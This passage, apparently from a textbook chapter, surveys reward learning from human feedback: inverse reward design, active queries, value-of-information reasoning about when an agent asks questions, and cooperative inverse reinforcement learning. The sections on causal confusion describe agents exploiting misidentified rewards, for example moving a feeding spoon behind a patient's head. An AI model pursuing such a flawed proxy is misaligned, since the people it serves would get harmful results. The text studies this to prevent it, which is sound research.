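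These findings conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different measures and different conditions. Label complexity is the number of labels a learner needs to reach a given accuracy, under stated assumptions about how the labels arise. A method can have optimal label complexity and still take hours to select each batch. Oh and colleagues took that selection time into account. When an automated judge provides labels almost for free, saving labels is not worth making selection take 20 times as long. It could be worth it with expert annotators if the method does reduce the number of labels needed, but Oh and colleagues' experiments give no assurance that it would.

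The source of the candidate pairs probably matters too. In online preference optimisation, the current model generates the pairs, so even a random pair reflects the kind of reply it gives. In a large fixed pool, many pairs may be redundant or irrelevant, so a selection rule has more to gain by avoiding them. This would fit both sets of results, but only an experiment that varied the pool alone could confirm it. The results also cover models only up to 7 billion parameters, so they don't settle what happens with much larger ones.

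All of these language-model labels are collected during training, by the thousand, from annotators or judges, and a few wasted ones hardly matter. The traveller might answer only three questions before she books the trip herself, so choosing good questions matters more for her agent than for a training run. The mini-golf study, in which each method learned from only 15 answers per person, is closer to her situation than any of the language-model experiments.

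## Asking about reward functions and untested situations

A proxy reward usually works in its designer's test cases, because she changes the weights until the agent behaves well there. Many other reward functions would have led to the same choices in those cases, so she may not find out that she wrote the wrong one until the agent meets a case where they lead to different choices.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a flight-booking agent. The table adapts that example. A traveller loses 1 point for every $10 of the fare, 5 for a change of planes and 3 for flying overnight.

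| Flight | Fare | Changes | Overnight | Her true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (test case) | $60 | 1 | yes | −14 |
| B (test case) | $70 | 0 | yes | −10 |
| C (test case) | $80 | 1 | no | −13 |
| D (later) | $60 | 0 | yes | −9 |
| E (later) | $80 | 0 | no | −8 |

She sets up the agent herself and tests it on flights A, B and C. At first she penalises only the fare, and the agent picks A. When she adds a penalty of 5 for changes, the agent picks B, which is the right answer, so she stops. She never thinks of penalising night flights, because the agent never wrongly picked one in her tests. Later the agent chooses between D and E and books D because D is cheaper.

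### The written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that the agent should treat the written reward function as evidence about the intended one. They assume that designers tend to write functions that produce good behaviour, by the designer's true standards, in the environment they have in mind. Let $\tilde\theta$ be the weights she wrote, $\tilde M$ the training environment, and $\tilde\phi$ the average feature totals (fares, changes and so on) that the agent collects there when it follows $\tilde\theta$. If $\theta$ is the true list of weights, the likelihood is

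$$P(\tilde\theta\mid\theta,\tilde M)\propto e^{\beta\,\theta^{\top}\tilde\phi}$$

The product $\theta^{\top}\tilde\phi$ is the true reward of the behaviour that her function produces. This is the Boltzmann-rational model again, with reward functions as the options. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is

$$P(\theta\mid\tilde\theta,\tilde M)\propto\frac{e^{\beta\,\theta^{\top}\tilde\phi}}{\tilde Z(\theta)}\,P(\theta),\qquad \tilde Z(\theta)=\int e^{\beta\,\theta^{\top}\tilde\phi(\theta')}\,d\theta'$$

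where the integral runs over every function $\theta'$ she could have written. The written weights enter only through the behaviour they produce, so a candidate gets no extra credit for looking like them.

Computing $\tilde Z$ exactly requires solving a planning problem for each possible $\theta'$, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it in two ways. The agent can use a random sample of reward functions, or it can run ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if it had seen $\beta$ demonstrations with the feature totals $\tilde\phi$.

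Suppose the agent considers two candidates for the traveller's true reward function, one with no penalty for night flights and one with a 3-point penalty. It gives them equal odds and uses $\beta=1$, and it assumes she could have written three functions, one leading to each of flights A, B and C. The probability that she writes the function that books B is 0.98 if night flights don't matter to her and 0.94 if they do. Seeing that function therefore lowers the agent's belief that they matter only from 0.50 to 0.49. An agent that took her function literally would be certain that they don't matter.

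Being unsure does not by itself change what the agent does. Maximising expected reward amounts to planning with the average reward function, under which D scores −7.5 and E scores −8, so the agent still books the night flight. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use risk-averse planning, which picks the trajectory $\xi$ with the best worst case over a set $\Theta$ of samples from the belief:

$$\xi^*=\arg\max_{\xi}\,\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\,\theta^{\top}\phi(\xi)$$

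The worst case is −9 for D and −8 for E, so the agent now books E. But this choice depends on where the reward scale has its zero. If the agent measures each flight against B, the one it booked in the test case, D is a point better under both candidates while E might be a point worse, so the agent goes back to D. In the paper's experiments, measuring against the average features of the training behaviour worked best. This makes the agent tend to avoid things that were absent from training, which helps with new terrain but doesn't help the traveller, because the agent had already booked a night flight.

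The experiment used grid maps with dirt, grass and a target, and the written reward covered only these. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps also contained 5% lava, which the true reward penalised heavily enough that the agent should avoid it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues counted how often agents entered the lava. In one version, the agent had a separate feature for lava, whose weight made no difference in training. In another, it had two sensors that agreed in training, but on lava one gave the reading for grass and the other the reading for the target. In both versions, the risk-averse agent entered the lava much less often than an agent that took the written reward literally.

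In the harder versions, the agent received 50 numbers per cell, with a different distribution for each terrain, and no lava feature. The results were close to those of the simple versions when the written reward was a function of these raw numbers, but every method did worse when it was a function of a classifier's output. The classifier's only labels were dirt, grass and target, so it was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as the target.

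No real designer took part in these experiments. The experimenters set the written rewards, choosing them at random in the simple versions. In those versions the true reward was a weighted sum of features the agent could see, so it was among the agent's hypotheses. In the harder versions the hypotheses could at best approximate it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say the method can't be expected to work unless the hypotheses can at least approximate the true reward. They also point out that an agent that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a pot of gold as carefully as lava. They expected that follow-up questions to the designer would be needed.

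### Choosing between reward functions

In active inverse reward design, the agent asks those questions by showing the designer a small set of candidate reward functions. She looks at the behaviour each would produce in the training environment and picks the best. The agent then updates its belief with the formula above, summing over the functions in that set instead of every function she could have written.

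A question can be informative even if all the reward functions it offers are bad. The agent could ask the traveller to choose between one function that penalises only the fare, which would lead it to book A, and another that penalises fares and night flights but ignores changes, which would lead it to book C. She wants neither flight, but both have one change, so her choice depends on whether avoiding a night flight is worth $20 to her. If she picks the function that leads to C, the agent's belief that nights matter to her rises from 0.49 to 0.85. The expected information gain from this question is about 0.30 bits. Asking her again for the best of all three functions would give only about 0.02 bits, because she will almost certainly choose the one that leads to B whether or not she minds flying at night.

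Mindermann and colleagues count possible answers to show that comparing reward functions can reveal more than picking the best one. A perfectly reliable designer who picks the best of 100 reward functions can give at most 100 different answers, so her choice provides at most 6.6 bits of information. If she compares them in pairs, she can in principle reveal their full ranking, which could provide up to 525 bits.

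The agent scores a query by its expected information gain. It builds the query greedily, adding one function at a time, as with batches of questions. In the tests, this worked as well as searching 10,000 random sets. The agent can also work out in advance how it would behave under each function in a pool of 100, so it doesn't have to plan while the designer waits. In another type of query, the agent fixes most of the weights and asks the designer to set one or two, as if with a slider.

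Mindermann and colleagues tested this on two tasks, choosing among 100 flights with 20 features each and moving around a grid with 20 hot or cold objects. They measured regret, the true reward an agent loses by not acting optimally, across 100 new environments. Even randomly chosen small queries beat the passive method after as few as five questions. Large queries did better on the first question, when the agent still had to find out which behaviour was best in training. Active selection beat random selection by a margin that grew with the number of questions, probably because a random question rarely addresses the little remaining uncertainty.

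The simulated designer answered according to the agent's own response model, with the same $\beta$, and the true reward came from the agent's own list of candidates, usually a million of them. These are about the most favourable conditions possible. In a less favourable test, the true reward contained interactions between features, but the agent assumed a plain weighted sum. Its uncertainty fell as it asked more questions, but its regret stayed high, so it had become confident in a wrong reward function. When its hypotheses included interactions, it learned them well, even though every reward function it asked about was still a plain weighted sum.

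Queries still cannot reveal how the human values a feature that never appears in the training environment, because no choice between behaviours there depends on it. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, addresses this by having the agent collect environments as it encounters them during operation. Once it has a batch, it asks the same query in each environment and carries the updated belief into the next batch. Meanwhile, it plans cautiously, for example by subtracting the variance of the predicted reward from its average.

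In simulated 12-by-12 grids, the single-environment method came close to the best behaviour after about 50 queries but never fully identified the reward function. The batch method identified it after one to six queries, but the human has to answer each query separately for every environment in the batch, so the fairer comparison is 10 to 30 answers against 50. When Liampas asked for only one answer per batch, the agent's belief never settled. When new features appeared with each batch, the agent needed about 40 answers. All the answers were simulated from a true reward that belonged to the agent's hypothesis set. The cautious planner reduced the variance, but while the agent was unsure, it often stayed near its starting point instead of going to the goal.

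If designers wait for difficult environments to turn up, the agent may fail in them first. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) have the agent search for these environments during development. The agent proposes the environment in which a revised reward function would be most informative, and the designer revises the function to work there too. In a simplified driving task that involved merging past other cars and obstacles, this method improved behaviour in unseen environments faster. They tested it with robotics experts and with simulated designers, whose true reward was a weighted sum of the same six features the agent used. The experts had no known true reward to compare against.

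### Building situations to ask about

An agent can go further and synthesise the behaviour it asks about, including behaviour it could not safely try. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, call their method ReQueST. The agent first acts at random and trains a model of how its world works. It then uses the model to construct imaginary trajectories, asks the human to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and trains an ensemble of reward networks on the labels. Each query solves

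$$\max_{\xi}\;J(\xi)+\lambda\log p(\xi)$$

where $p(\xi)$ is the model's estimate of how likely the trajectory is, $\lambda$ sets how realistic it has to be, and $J$ is one of four scores. One favours trajectories on which the networks disagree, and another favours trajectories unlike any the human has labelled. A third looks for the lowest predicted reward, so that the human can confirm what counts as unsafe.

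The remaining score selects behaviour with the *highest* predicted reward, and it exposes reward errors most directly. If the reward model has a flaw that an agent could exploit, a search for high reward will tend to find it. The human can then label the proposed behaviour bad before any agent carries it out. Disagreement alone can miss such a flaw, because the networks may all have learned the same mistake.

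In a navigation task, training always started in one corner, and a trap lay near the opposite corner, where the test began. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. Reddy and colleagues compared it with two methods that could ask only about places they had reached in training. These never learned about the trap, and their agents ended up in it 75% of the time. The comparison favoured ReQueST by design, since the training environment kept the other methods from encountering the trap. A version that asked about random imaginary states also learned the task, but more slowly, so most of the gain in this task probably came from being able to ask about the trap at all. The four scores made a bigger difference in a car-racing game.

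The simulated human labelled every state correctly, using the same three categories as the reward model, so the model had the right form for the labels. A person might have found some of the queries hard to answer. In navigation, the method worked best with no realism requirement, so queries could include positions the agent couldn't reach, but in car racing it worked best when every trajectory had to be feasible. The random exploration used to train the world model may also take the agent into unsafe states, although later tasks can reuse the model.

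Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) combine invented environments with comparisons in *CRED*. The agent draws several different lists of weights from its belief, plans the best trajectory for each, and looks for the most informative pair. An outer search changes the environment to make that pair more informative, for instance by turning a grass path into gravel. They report that, in simulation, this method learned more accurate reward functions from fewer questions than earlier methods. People in their user study also reported less mental effort and preferred the system. The agent assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of listed features, so the results don't show what happens when a feature is missing from the list.

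### When more comparisons leave a wrong cue in place

Suppose that in every pair of options a human sees, the options differ by the same amount on the true cue as on an irrelevant one. A reward function based on the true cue and one based on the irrelevant cue then assign the same probability to any given answer. The answers therefore can't change the odds between the two functions, no matter how many the human gives or how well the system chooses among those pairs.

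In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found something similar in simulated robot tasks. They trained neural reward models on 52,326 comparisons, then trained some agents on the learned rewards and others on the true rewards.

| Task | Correct on unseen comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
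|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, where the distance to the mouth and the *signed* difference in position rise and fall together. The model learned to use the signed difference, so its predicted reward kept rising as the spoon moved past the patient's face and behind the head. The learned rewards were also higher for these failed policies than for policies trained on the true reward, which rules out poor training of the agent as the explanation.

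Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 60% in feeding, but only from 0% to 1.3% in scratching. In a running task whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, 7,140 comparisons were enough to learn a roughly correct reward. When the simulated human made occasional errors, more comparisons seemed to make results worse, even though fewer than 3% of the answers were wrong. When Tien and colleagues left the food particles out of the reward model's input, success in feeding fell from 97% to 4% because the agent brought the spoon to the mouth without keeping any food on it.

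All the answers came from the true reward function, with or without added noise. The networks could in principle have learned that function in the main experiments, where they received every feature needed to compute it, but not when the food was hidden.

Tien and colleagues also tried collecting comparisons from the agent's latest behaviour, which should reveal a spoon behind the head. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten new trajectories, compared them with each other and with the old ones, and trained further. The reward model still predicted the comparisons well, and the agent still performed badly. This is evidence against relying on iteration alone, but weaker evidence against active learning, because they compared every pair instead of choosing informative ones and the experiment was preliminary. ReQueST corrected this kind of error, but in a much simpler world and with a label on every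 step, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) tested active selection. In some of their six grid tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves. In the training data, still water is a good sign that the agent has reached the goal. Choosing pairs from a fixed pool by information gain or volume removal often gave results that were statistically indistinguishable from those of standard training. Information gain had a lower average return than standard training on the simplest task (7.3 against 12.9) and a higher one on a task with lava (13.3 against 8.7).

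Chen and colleagues' own method picks the single trajectory whose place in a ranking would be most informative, then places it through a few comparisons. Each placement implies a preference between the new trajectory and every other one in the ranking, so the model gets many more training pairs from the same number of answers. The method had the best average on five of the six tasks, though with five runs per task they call the statistical evidence not particularly strong. The preferences were also synthetic and contained little noise. A few wrong answers could misplace a trajectory and make many of the implied pairs wrong.

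More recent work supports the finding that comparisons alone can stop helping. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), standard methods improved only slightly between 200 and 2,000 comparisons per task, because the extra data reinforced irrelevant cues. A method that also used a stated reason for the preference kept improving. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) had proposed, as a direction for research, that agents ask for reasons where they are least sure which features matter, but it did not test the idea. Giving a reason takes more effort than clicking, and it helps only if the reason is the true one.

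Ties can provide the same information with less effort. If a human calls two answers equally good and one is twice as long, length can't matter much to her. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) chooses which ties to train on from a fixed pool to reduce a model's reliance on irrelevant features. It contrasts this with active preference methods, which usually choose comparisons to save labels or reduce uncertainty. An agent can be quite certain about a wrong cue, and a method that selects questions by uncertainty would not prioritize questions about that cue.

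## Deciding whether to ask or to act

An agent that has found the best available question does not have to ask it. Every question takes some of the human's time, and the answer may not improve the agent's choice enough to justify asking.

### The value of an answer

Value of information measures the benefit of an answer in the same units as the reward. It is the reward the agent can expect if it acts after hearing the answer, minus the reward it can expect if it acts now. For a question $Q$,

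$$\text{VOI}(Q)=\sum_{q\in Q}\bar P(q)\,\max_a\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[r_\theta(a)\mid q\big]-\max_a\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[r_\theta(a)\big]$$

where $\bar P(q)$ is again the probability of answer $q$, and $a$ ranges over the actions the agent could take. If $c(Q)$ is what the question costs the human, in the same units, the agent should ask only if $\text{VOI}(Q)>c(Q)$.

The travel agent starts with a probability of 0.6 that the traveller is the time type. If it acts now, it should book the flight, which has an expected reward of $0.6\times10+0.4\times2=6.8$, compared with 5.0 for the train. If the agent knew her type, it would always book the right trip, and the expected reward would be $0.6\times10+0.4\times8=9.2$. A perfect answer is therefore worth $9.2-6.8=2.4$. No question about her type can be worth more than that, so if any interruption would reduce her reward by 3 points, the agent can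 book without comparing questions.

Her actual answers are noisy, with $\beta=0.2$. If she answers "flight", the agent books the flight and expects 8.7. If she answers "train", it books the train and expects 6.6. The two answers have probabilities 0.574 and 0.426, so the agent expects about 7.8 on average if it asks, which makes "flight or train?" worth about 1.0. All of that value comes from the answer "train", because the agent would have booked the flight anyway.

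The right seat is worth only 0.5 points. An agent that guesses between window and aisle is right half the time, so knowing her preference adds 0.25 points on average. The seat question is worth a quarter as much as the trip question, even though it yields about four times as many bits. If each question subtracts 0.5 points, the agent should ask about the trip and guess the seat.

Before subtracting any penalty for asking, the value of information is never negative, because the agent can always ignore the answer. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this well-known result. The result holds only if the agent's model of how the user responds is correct and asking doesn't change the available actions. If the traveller answers at random but the agent assumes $\beta=0.2$, the agent will book the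 train half the time, and its expected reward will fall from 6.8 to 5.9.

The calculation also depends on how often the agent will use the answer. If the agent is about to book ten similar trips, the same question is worth about 10 points instead of 1, and the traveller still answers it only once.

### Questions that are only worth asking together

The formula assumes that the agent asks one question and then acts. This one-step lookahead can make an agent stop asking too soon.

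Suppose the traveller has answered "flight" once, so the agent's belief that she is the time type is 0.84. The agent would switch to the train only if this belief fell below 0.46. One answer of "train" would lower it only to 0.57, so asking just one more question has zero value. Two such answers would lower it to 0.26. If her answers are independent given her type, a plan to ask once more, and then a second time only if she says "train", is worth 0.34 points and takes 1.29 questions on average. At 0.1 points per question, this plan is clearly worthwhile, but an agent that looks only one step ahead books the flight immediately.

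Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem in a setting where the agent sees the reward for an action only if it pays a fee. It aims to maximise total reward minus total fees. In the simplest case, the agent chooses repeatedly among several options whose average rewards it doesn't know, for a known number of rounds. A single observation usually doesn't change which option looks best, so an agent that looks only one step ahead places little or no value on observing.

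The best strategy in this setting is to request observations at the start and then stop for good. If the agent skips an observation, it faces the next round with the same uncertainty and less time to use what it might learn. Working out exactly when to stop is impractical, though, because with yes-or-no rewards, $K$ options and $n$ rounds, the number of possible beliefs grows as $n^{2K}$. Five options and 100 rounds give about $10^{20}$.

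Krueger and colleagues propose a shortcut. The agent estimates the number of observations $\hat m$ it would need to change its mind, and it pays the fee $c$ only if

$$c\,\hat m<\alpha\times(\text{expected loss from committing now})$$

where the designer sets $\alpha$. For the traveller at a belief of 0.84, $\hat m$ is 2. The expected loss from booking the flight is 0.97, since there is a 16% chance of losing 6 points. With $\alpha=1$ and a cost of 0.1 per question, the agent asks, as it should. It would also ask at a cost of 0.3, when the plan above costs 0.39 on average and brings in only 0.34. The shortcut compares the cost with everything the agent stands to lose by committing, although noisy answers can recover only part of that.

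In simulations with fees of 2 and 50, the shortcut never quite beat the best alternative, but its performance held up better when the fee changed. Krueger and colleagues also tested methods based on value of information in tasks with several steps. These methods did well in a corridor where the agent had a choice only near the end, because they didn't ask about places it had to pass through anyway. In another task they earned more reward than other methods but did worse overall once fees were subtracted. Never asking did remarkably well in that task when the fee was high. The team did not consider these experiments a rigorous evaluation.

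A more general approach is to plan over future beliefs as well as future actions. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) does this by simulating possible sequences of actions and observations. An agent that plans this way can in principle find the two-question plan, though this takes more computation.

### Interruptions, delays and corrections

Krueger and colleagues point out that a person is burdened by having to stay ready to answer at any moment, as well as by the time spent answering. They suggest a penalty for asking that varies with the situation. The traveller, for example, may be happy to answer while planning her week but not in the middle of a meeting.

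Delay can also remove options. Suppose the flight might sell out before the traveller replies, leaving only the train, which has an expected reward of 5.0. If the chance of that happening is above 36%, the agent should book the flight now, even if answering the question would be no burden to her.

Mistakes that she cannot undo make asking more valuable, while mistakes that she can cheaply undo make it less valuable. Suppose she answers questions perfectly and will change a wrong booking for a cost of $k$ points, which covers the fee and the trouble. If the agent books the flight without asking, there is a 40% chance that she will have to switch to the train, so acting now is worth

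$$0.6\times10+0.4\times(8-k)=9.2-0.4k$$

Asking first is worth $9.2-c$, so the agent should ask only if $c<0.4k$. When a change takes away 1 point, a question that takes away 0.5 is not worth asking, because she would always have to answer it but would need to correct the booking only 40% of the time. When a change takes away 6 points or more, she gains nothing by switching, so acting now is again worth 6.8, and the agent should ask if the question takes away less than 2.4.

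This calculation assumes the traveller notices the mistake while she can still change the booking. The agent could instead propose a booking and wait for her approval, but then it would interrupt her every time.

### Estimating value with a language model

The traveller has only two types, but a request in ordinary language can mean many things. For example, the question "Who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*?" could refer to the 1947 film, the 1994 remake or a television version. REVOIR, a method from Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, uses a language model to approximate each part of the calculation. In the question-answering experiments, the agent proceeds as follows.

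1. It has the language model propose five hypotheses about what the human means.
2. The model scores each hypothesis from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. The agent rescales the scores so that they add up to 1 and uses them as its belief.
3. The agent drafts the answer it would give now. The model scores this draft under each hypothesis, and the agent takes the weighted average. If the 1947 film has a weight of 0.7 and the draft names only the actor from that film, the average might be about 0.7.
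4. The agent drafts five questions. For each one, it simulates the reply of a human who meant each hypothesis, updates its weights, drafts a new answer and scores it. The average of these scores, minus the costs of the question and the reply, is the value of asking.
5. If the best question has a higher value than answering now, the agent asks it and starts again with the real reply. Otherwise it answers.

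In this example, asking "Which version?" might raise the expected score from 0.7 to nearly 1. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use "value of information" to mean the whole expected reward after the answer instead of the improvement, but this doesn't change the result of the comparison. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss the kind of plan described above.

REVOIR was tested on ADAPT, a text-based household simulation in which the agent prepares breakfast for someone with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. The score is the share of these preferences that the result satisfies. REVOIR had to ask all its questions before starting work, while the competing methods could also ask along the way. In the table, "familiar profiles" are those used to train the fine-tuned policies and given as examples to one version of REVOIR.

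| Method | Familiar profiles | New profiles | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned policy (Reflection-DPO) | 44.1% | 42.9% | about 10 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | about 22 |
| REVOIR without example profiles | 51.5% | 49.5% | about 2 |
| REVOIR with example profiles | 58.8% | 56.0% | about 2 |
| Agent that knows the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

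With example profiles, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with about 44% for the fine-tuned policy, while asking about one fifth as many questions. The 56% better indicates how well it would serve a new person, because the 59% came from tests with familiar profiles, where the examples included the profile of the person it was serving. REVOIR also outperformed the agent that always asks, but only when it had the examples. Without them, it did about as well as that agent while asking far fewer questions.

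The improvement also depended on how the agent represented preferences, because an agent can't estimate the value of a question well if its hypotheses are poor. These results come from a version that tracks a separate probability for each preference. When the agent instead weighed complete sets of preferences, without examples, it satisfied only 33–36%, about the same as an ordinary prompted agent.

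The other benchmark, CondAmbigQA, consists of ambiguous factual questions like the one about Santa. A language model scored the final answers from 0 to 1. Only messages over a word limit were penalized, and the penalty rose with length. The table gives results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. In one setting the agent's answer ended the conversation, and in the other the human could correct the answer.

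| Method | Questions, no corrections | Score | Questions + corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, short word limit | 1.9 | 0.537 | 1.0 + 1.3 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, long word limit | 5.2 | 0.550 | 2.4 + 1.2 | 0.569 |
| Information gain, short word limit | 2.0 | 0.526 | 2.2 + 1.4 | 0.560 |
| Information gain, long word limit | 8.2 | 0.529 | 7.8 + 1.5 | 0.556 |
| Ordinary prompted agent | 3.8 | 0.541 | 4.5 + 0.6 | 0.568 |
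| Answers immediately | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |

The differences in score are small, so with this model the main benefit is fewer questions. With two larger models, REVOIR also answered more accurately than the prompted agents when corrections were impossible. The version that chose by information gain kept asking long after its answers had stopped improving, because its criterion rewarded any reduction in uncertainty.

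REVOIR also asked fewer questions when corrections became possible. It estimates the chance of a correction as 1 minus the weight of its leading hypothesis, which for the traveller would be 0.4, as in the calculation above. With the long word limit, its questions fell from 5.2 to 2.4, and the total of questions and corrections also fell. With the short limit, its questions fell by about half, but the total rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2. The total also rose for the other methods that asked questions.

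Language models played the humans in both benchmarks. To check the simulated human in CondAmbigQA, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked nine people whether the final answers would have satisfied them. The people agreed with the simulator in 72 of 89 conversations, but with only 8 of its 18 rejections. In six of the other ten, the answer looked satisfactory but conflicted with the question's intended meaning. Real people may let such errors pass, so relying on later correction could work less well than the simulation suggests.

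### Adapting to a stated cost

Besides guessing or asking, a model can answer several interpretations at once. In the CondAmbigQA tests, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often did this without being told to. For example, it listed the actors from five versions of the Santa story. Its immediate answers scored higher than those of every method that asked questions, except when the model used minimal reasoning. However, the scoring did not penalise length, and someone listening to the answer while driving might prefer a question to a long list.

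Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained a model to choose among the three options according to costs stated in its prompt. Its reward for a conversation is

$$R=\text{accuracy}-\alpha\times(\text{number of questions})-\beta\times(\text{words in the final answer})$$

where accuracy measures, from 0 to 100, how well the words of the answer match those of the correct one. The letters are new here: $\alpha$ is the cost of a question and $\beta$ the cost of a word. If a question would raise expected accuracy by 10 points, it is worth asking when $\alpha=2$ but not when $\alpha=20$. If listing several interpretations brings the same improvement but adds 20 words, it is worthwhile at $\beta=0.1$ but not at $\beta=0.7$.

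One copy of Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model, played the human and another played the agent. For each ambiguous question, the researchers sampled many conversations under different penalties. They then found the sequence of actions with the highest average reward across the question's possible meanings. Averaging kept them from choosing a sequence because of one lucky guess. They fine-tuned the agent on the best conversations that followed the chosen sequence, and repeated the whole process three times.

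| Average reward on ambiguous questions | General knowledge (AmbigQA) | Financial documents (PACIFIC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted with the costs | −34.5 | 11.5 |
| Always answers directly | 1.3 | 42.4 |
| Always asks first | −9.6 | 45.5 |
| Trained policy | 6.6 | 54.3 |
| Best sequence in hindsight | 15.8 | 65.2 |

Without training, stating the penalties for questions and words in the prompt did not work. On AmbigQA, the untrained model asked *more* often as the penalty for questions rose. After training, it asked less often when that penalty was higher and gave fewer lists when the penalty for words was higher. It also adjusted smoothly to penalties between those it had seen in training.

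Some of the higher reward came from better answers rather than better decisions about when to ask. On unambiguous AmbigQA questions, the trained policy's accuracy was 41.3, against 35.6 for the original model when it always answered directly. The agent could ask at most one question, and the human was simulated. The largest practical gap is that somebody has to set the penalties. A traveller is unlikely to know how many points to deduct for a question, and Berant and colleagues leave inferring this from her behaviour to future work.

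### Timing in long tasks

In these tests, the agent asked its questions before giving an answer or carrying out a plan. In a task with dozens of steps, it can also ask partway through, when earlier steps may already depend on a wrong assumption. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, describe this with a simple bound. Let $C(t)$ be the share of the agent's actions up to time $t$ that depend on the missing information. If the agent can't undo those actions, then

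$$\text{VOI}(t)\le\text{VOI}(0)\,\big(1-C(t)\big)$$

The value of learning the goal should fall quickly as the task proceeds, since nearly every step depends on it. The value of learning where to find some data should fall more slowly, because only some steps use the data and the agent may find it anyway.

To test this, they took 84 tasks with incomplete instructions and supplied the missing information at a fixed point, whether or not the agent would have asked for it. This point came after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the agent usually needed with full instructions. For comparison, they also ran each task with full instructions and with no clarification. The experiment used four models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and, on one benchmark, DeepSeek V3.2) and more than 6,000 runs. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts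 succeeded, for short tool-using tasks (MCP-Atlas) and software repairs (SWE-Bench Pro).

| Missing information | Full instructions | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool use | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Data source, tool use | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, software | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.71–0.81 after 50%; 0.67 at 50% | 0.71 | 0.46 |
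| Data source, software | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

In the tool-using tasks, learning the goal 10% of the way through restored nearly all of the lost performance. At 30%, the success rate fell to 0.50, and by 70% the information no longer helped. In one example, the human wanted a CSV file, but the agents had assumed JSON. Agents that learned this halfway through had to discard several steps, and those that learned it at 90% had already finished in the wrong format. Information about a data source became less useful more gradually.

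Gulati and colleagues state in their abstract that clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no clarification. Their detailed results don't support this as a general rule. In the software tasks, information supplied 90% of the way through still gave clearly higher success rates than none, possibly because an agent can go back and edit code, so fewer of its earlier steps are irreversible. Even in the tool-using tasks, information supplied at 90% gave noticeably lower success rates than none only when it concerned a data source, a comparison based on 28 combinations of task and model. Background information supplied at 70% also did worse than none, but with only five combinations. The results for information about goals are based on 18 combinations in the tool-using tasks and 21 in the software tasks. On a third benchmark, which simulates office work, success rates were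 too low to show a reliable effect from the timing of information about goals.

The experiment measured how useful an answer is at each point, but not the effort a person spends giving it. That effort is a reason not to ask everything at the start. In another example, agents were told about a customer database but not which table held the records, and they often found the table by looking through the database. An agent can reasonably search first in that case and ask only if the search fails, but it should settle the file format before it begins.

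## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as a two-player game

In the calculations so far, the human answers questions with fixed probabilities. In a CIRL game, she can instead choose her answers and actions based on what the agent will learn from them.

### From a hidden goal to a second player

The hidden-goal MDP comes from *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014). In this model, the human starts each episode with one goal from a finite list, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open. She and the agent take turns, and the agent can use its turn to do nothing. The agent observes the state of the world and everything she does, and it tries to maximise the total reward under her goal.

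Fern and colleagues model the human with a fixed policy, not necessarily a good one, that gives the probability of each of her actions for each state and goal. The agent can therefore treat her as part of the environment, and it faces a POMDP in which only the goal is hidden. Fern and colleagues proved that finding the best help is still PSPACE-complete, even when actions have deterministic effects, so no known efficient algorithm solves every case. Their approximate methods nevertheless reduced people's effort substantially in two game-like tasks, and they report the same for finding folders on a computer.

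A fixed human policy can include some teaching if the modeller writes it in beforehand. But the model can't explain why the human would teach, or predict how she would change her behaviour if the agent became a better learner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled the human as a second decision-maker who chooses her policy as the agent chooses its own.

### The elements of the game

A CIRL game is a Markov game (an MDP with more than one decision-maker) in which both players receive the same reward. The table lists its elements, with $H$ for the human and $R$ for the agent, which the paper calls a robot. The last column gives the paper's example, in which the human and the robot make office supplies.

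| Element | Meaning | Office supplies |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | states of the world | paperclips and staples she owns, and the round |
| $A_H$ | the human's actions | 2 staples, 1 of each, or 2 paperclips |
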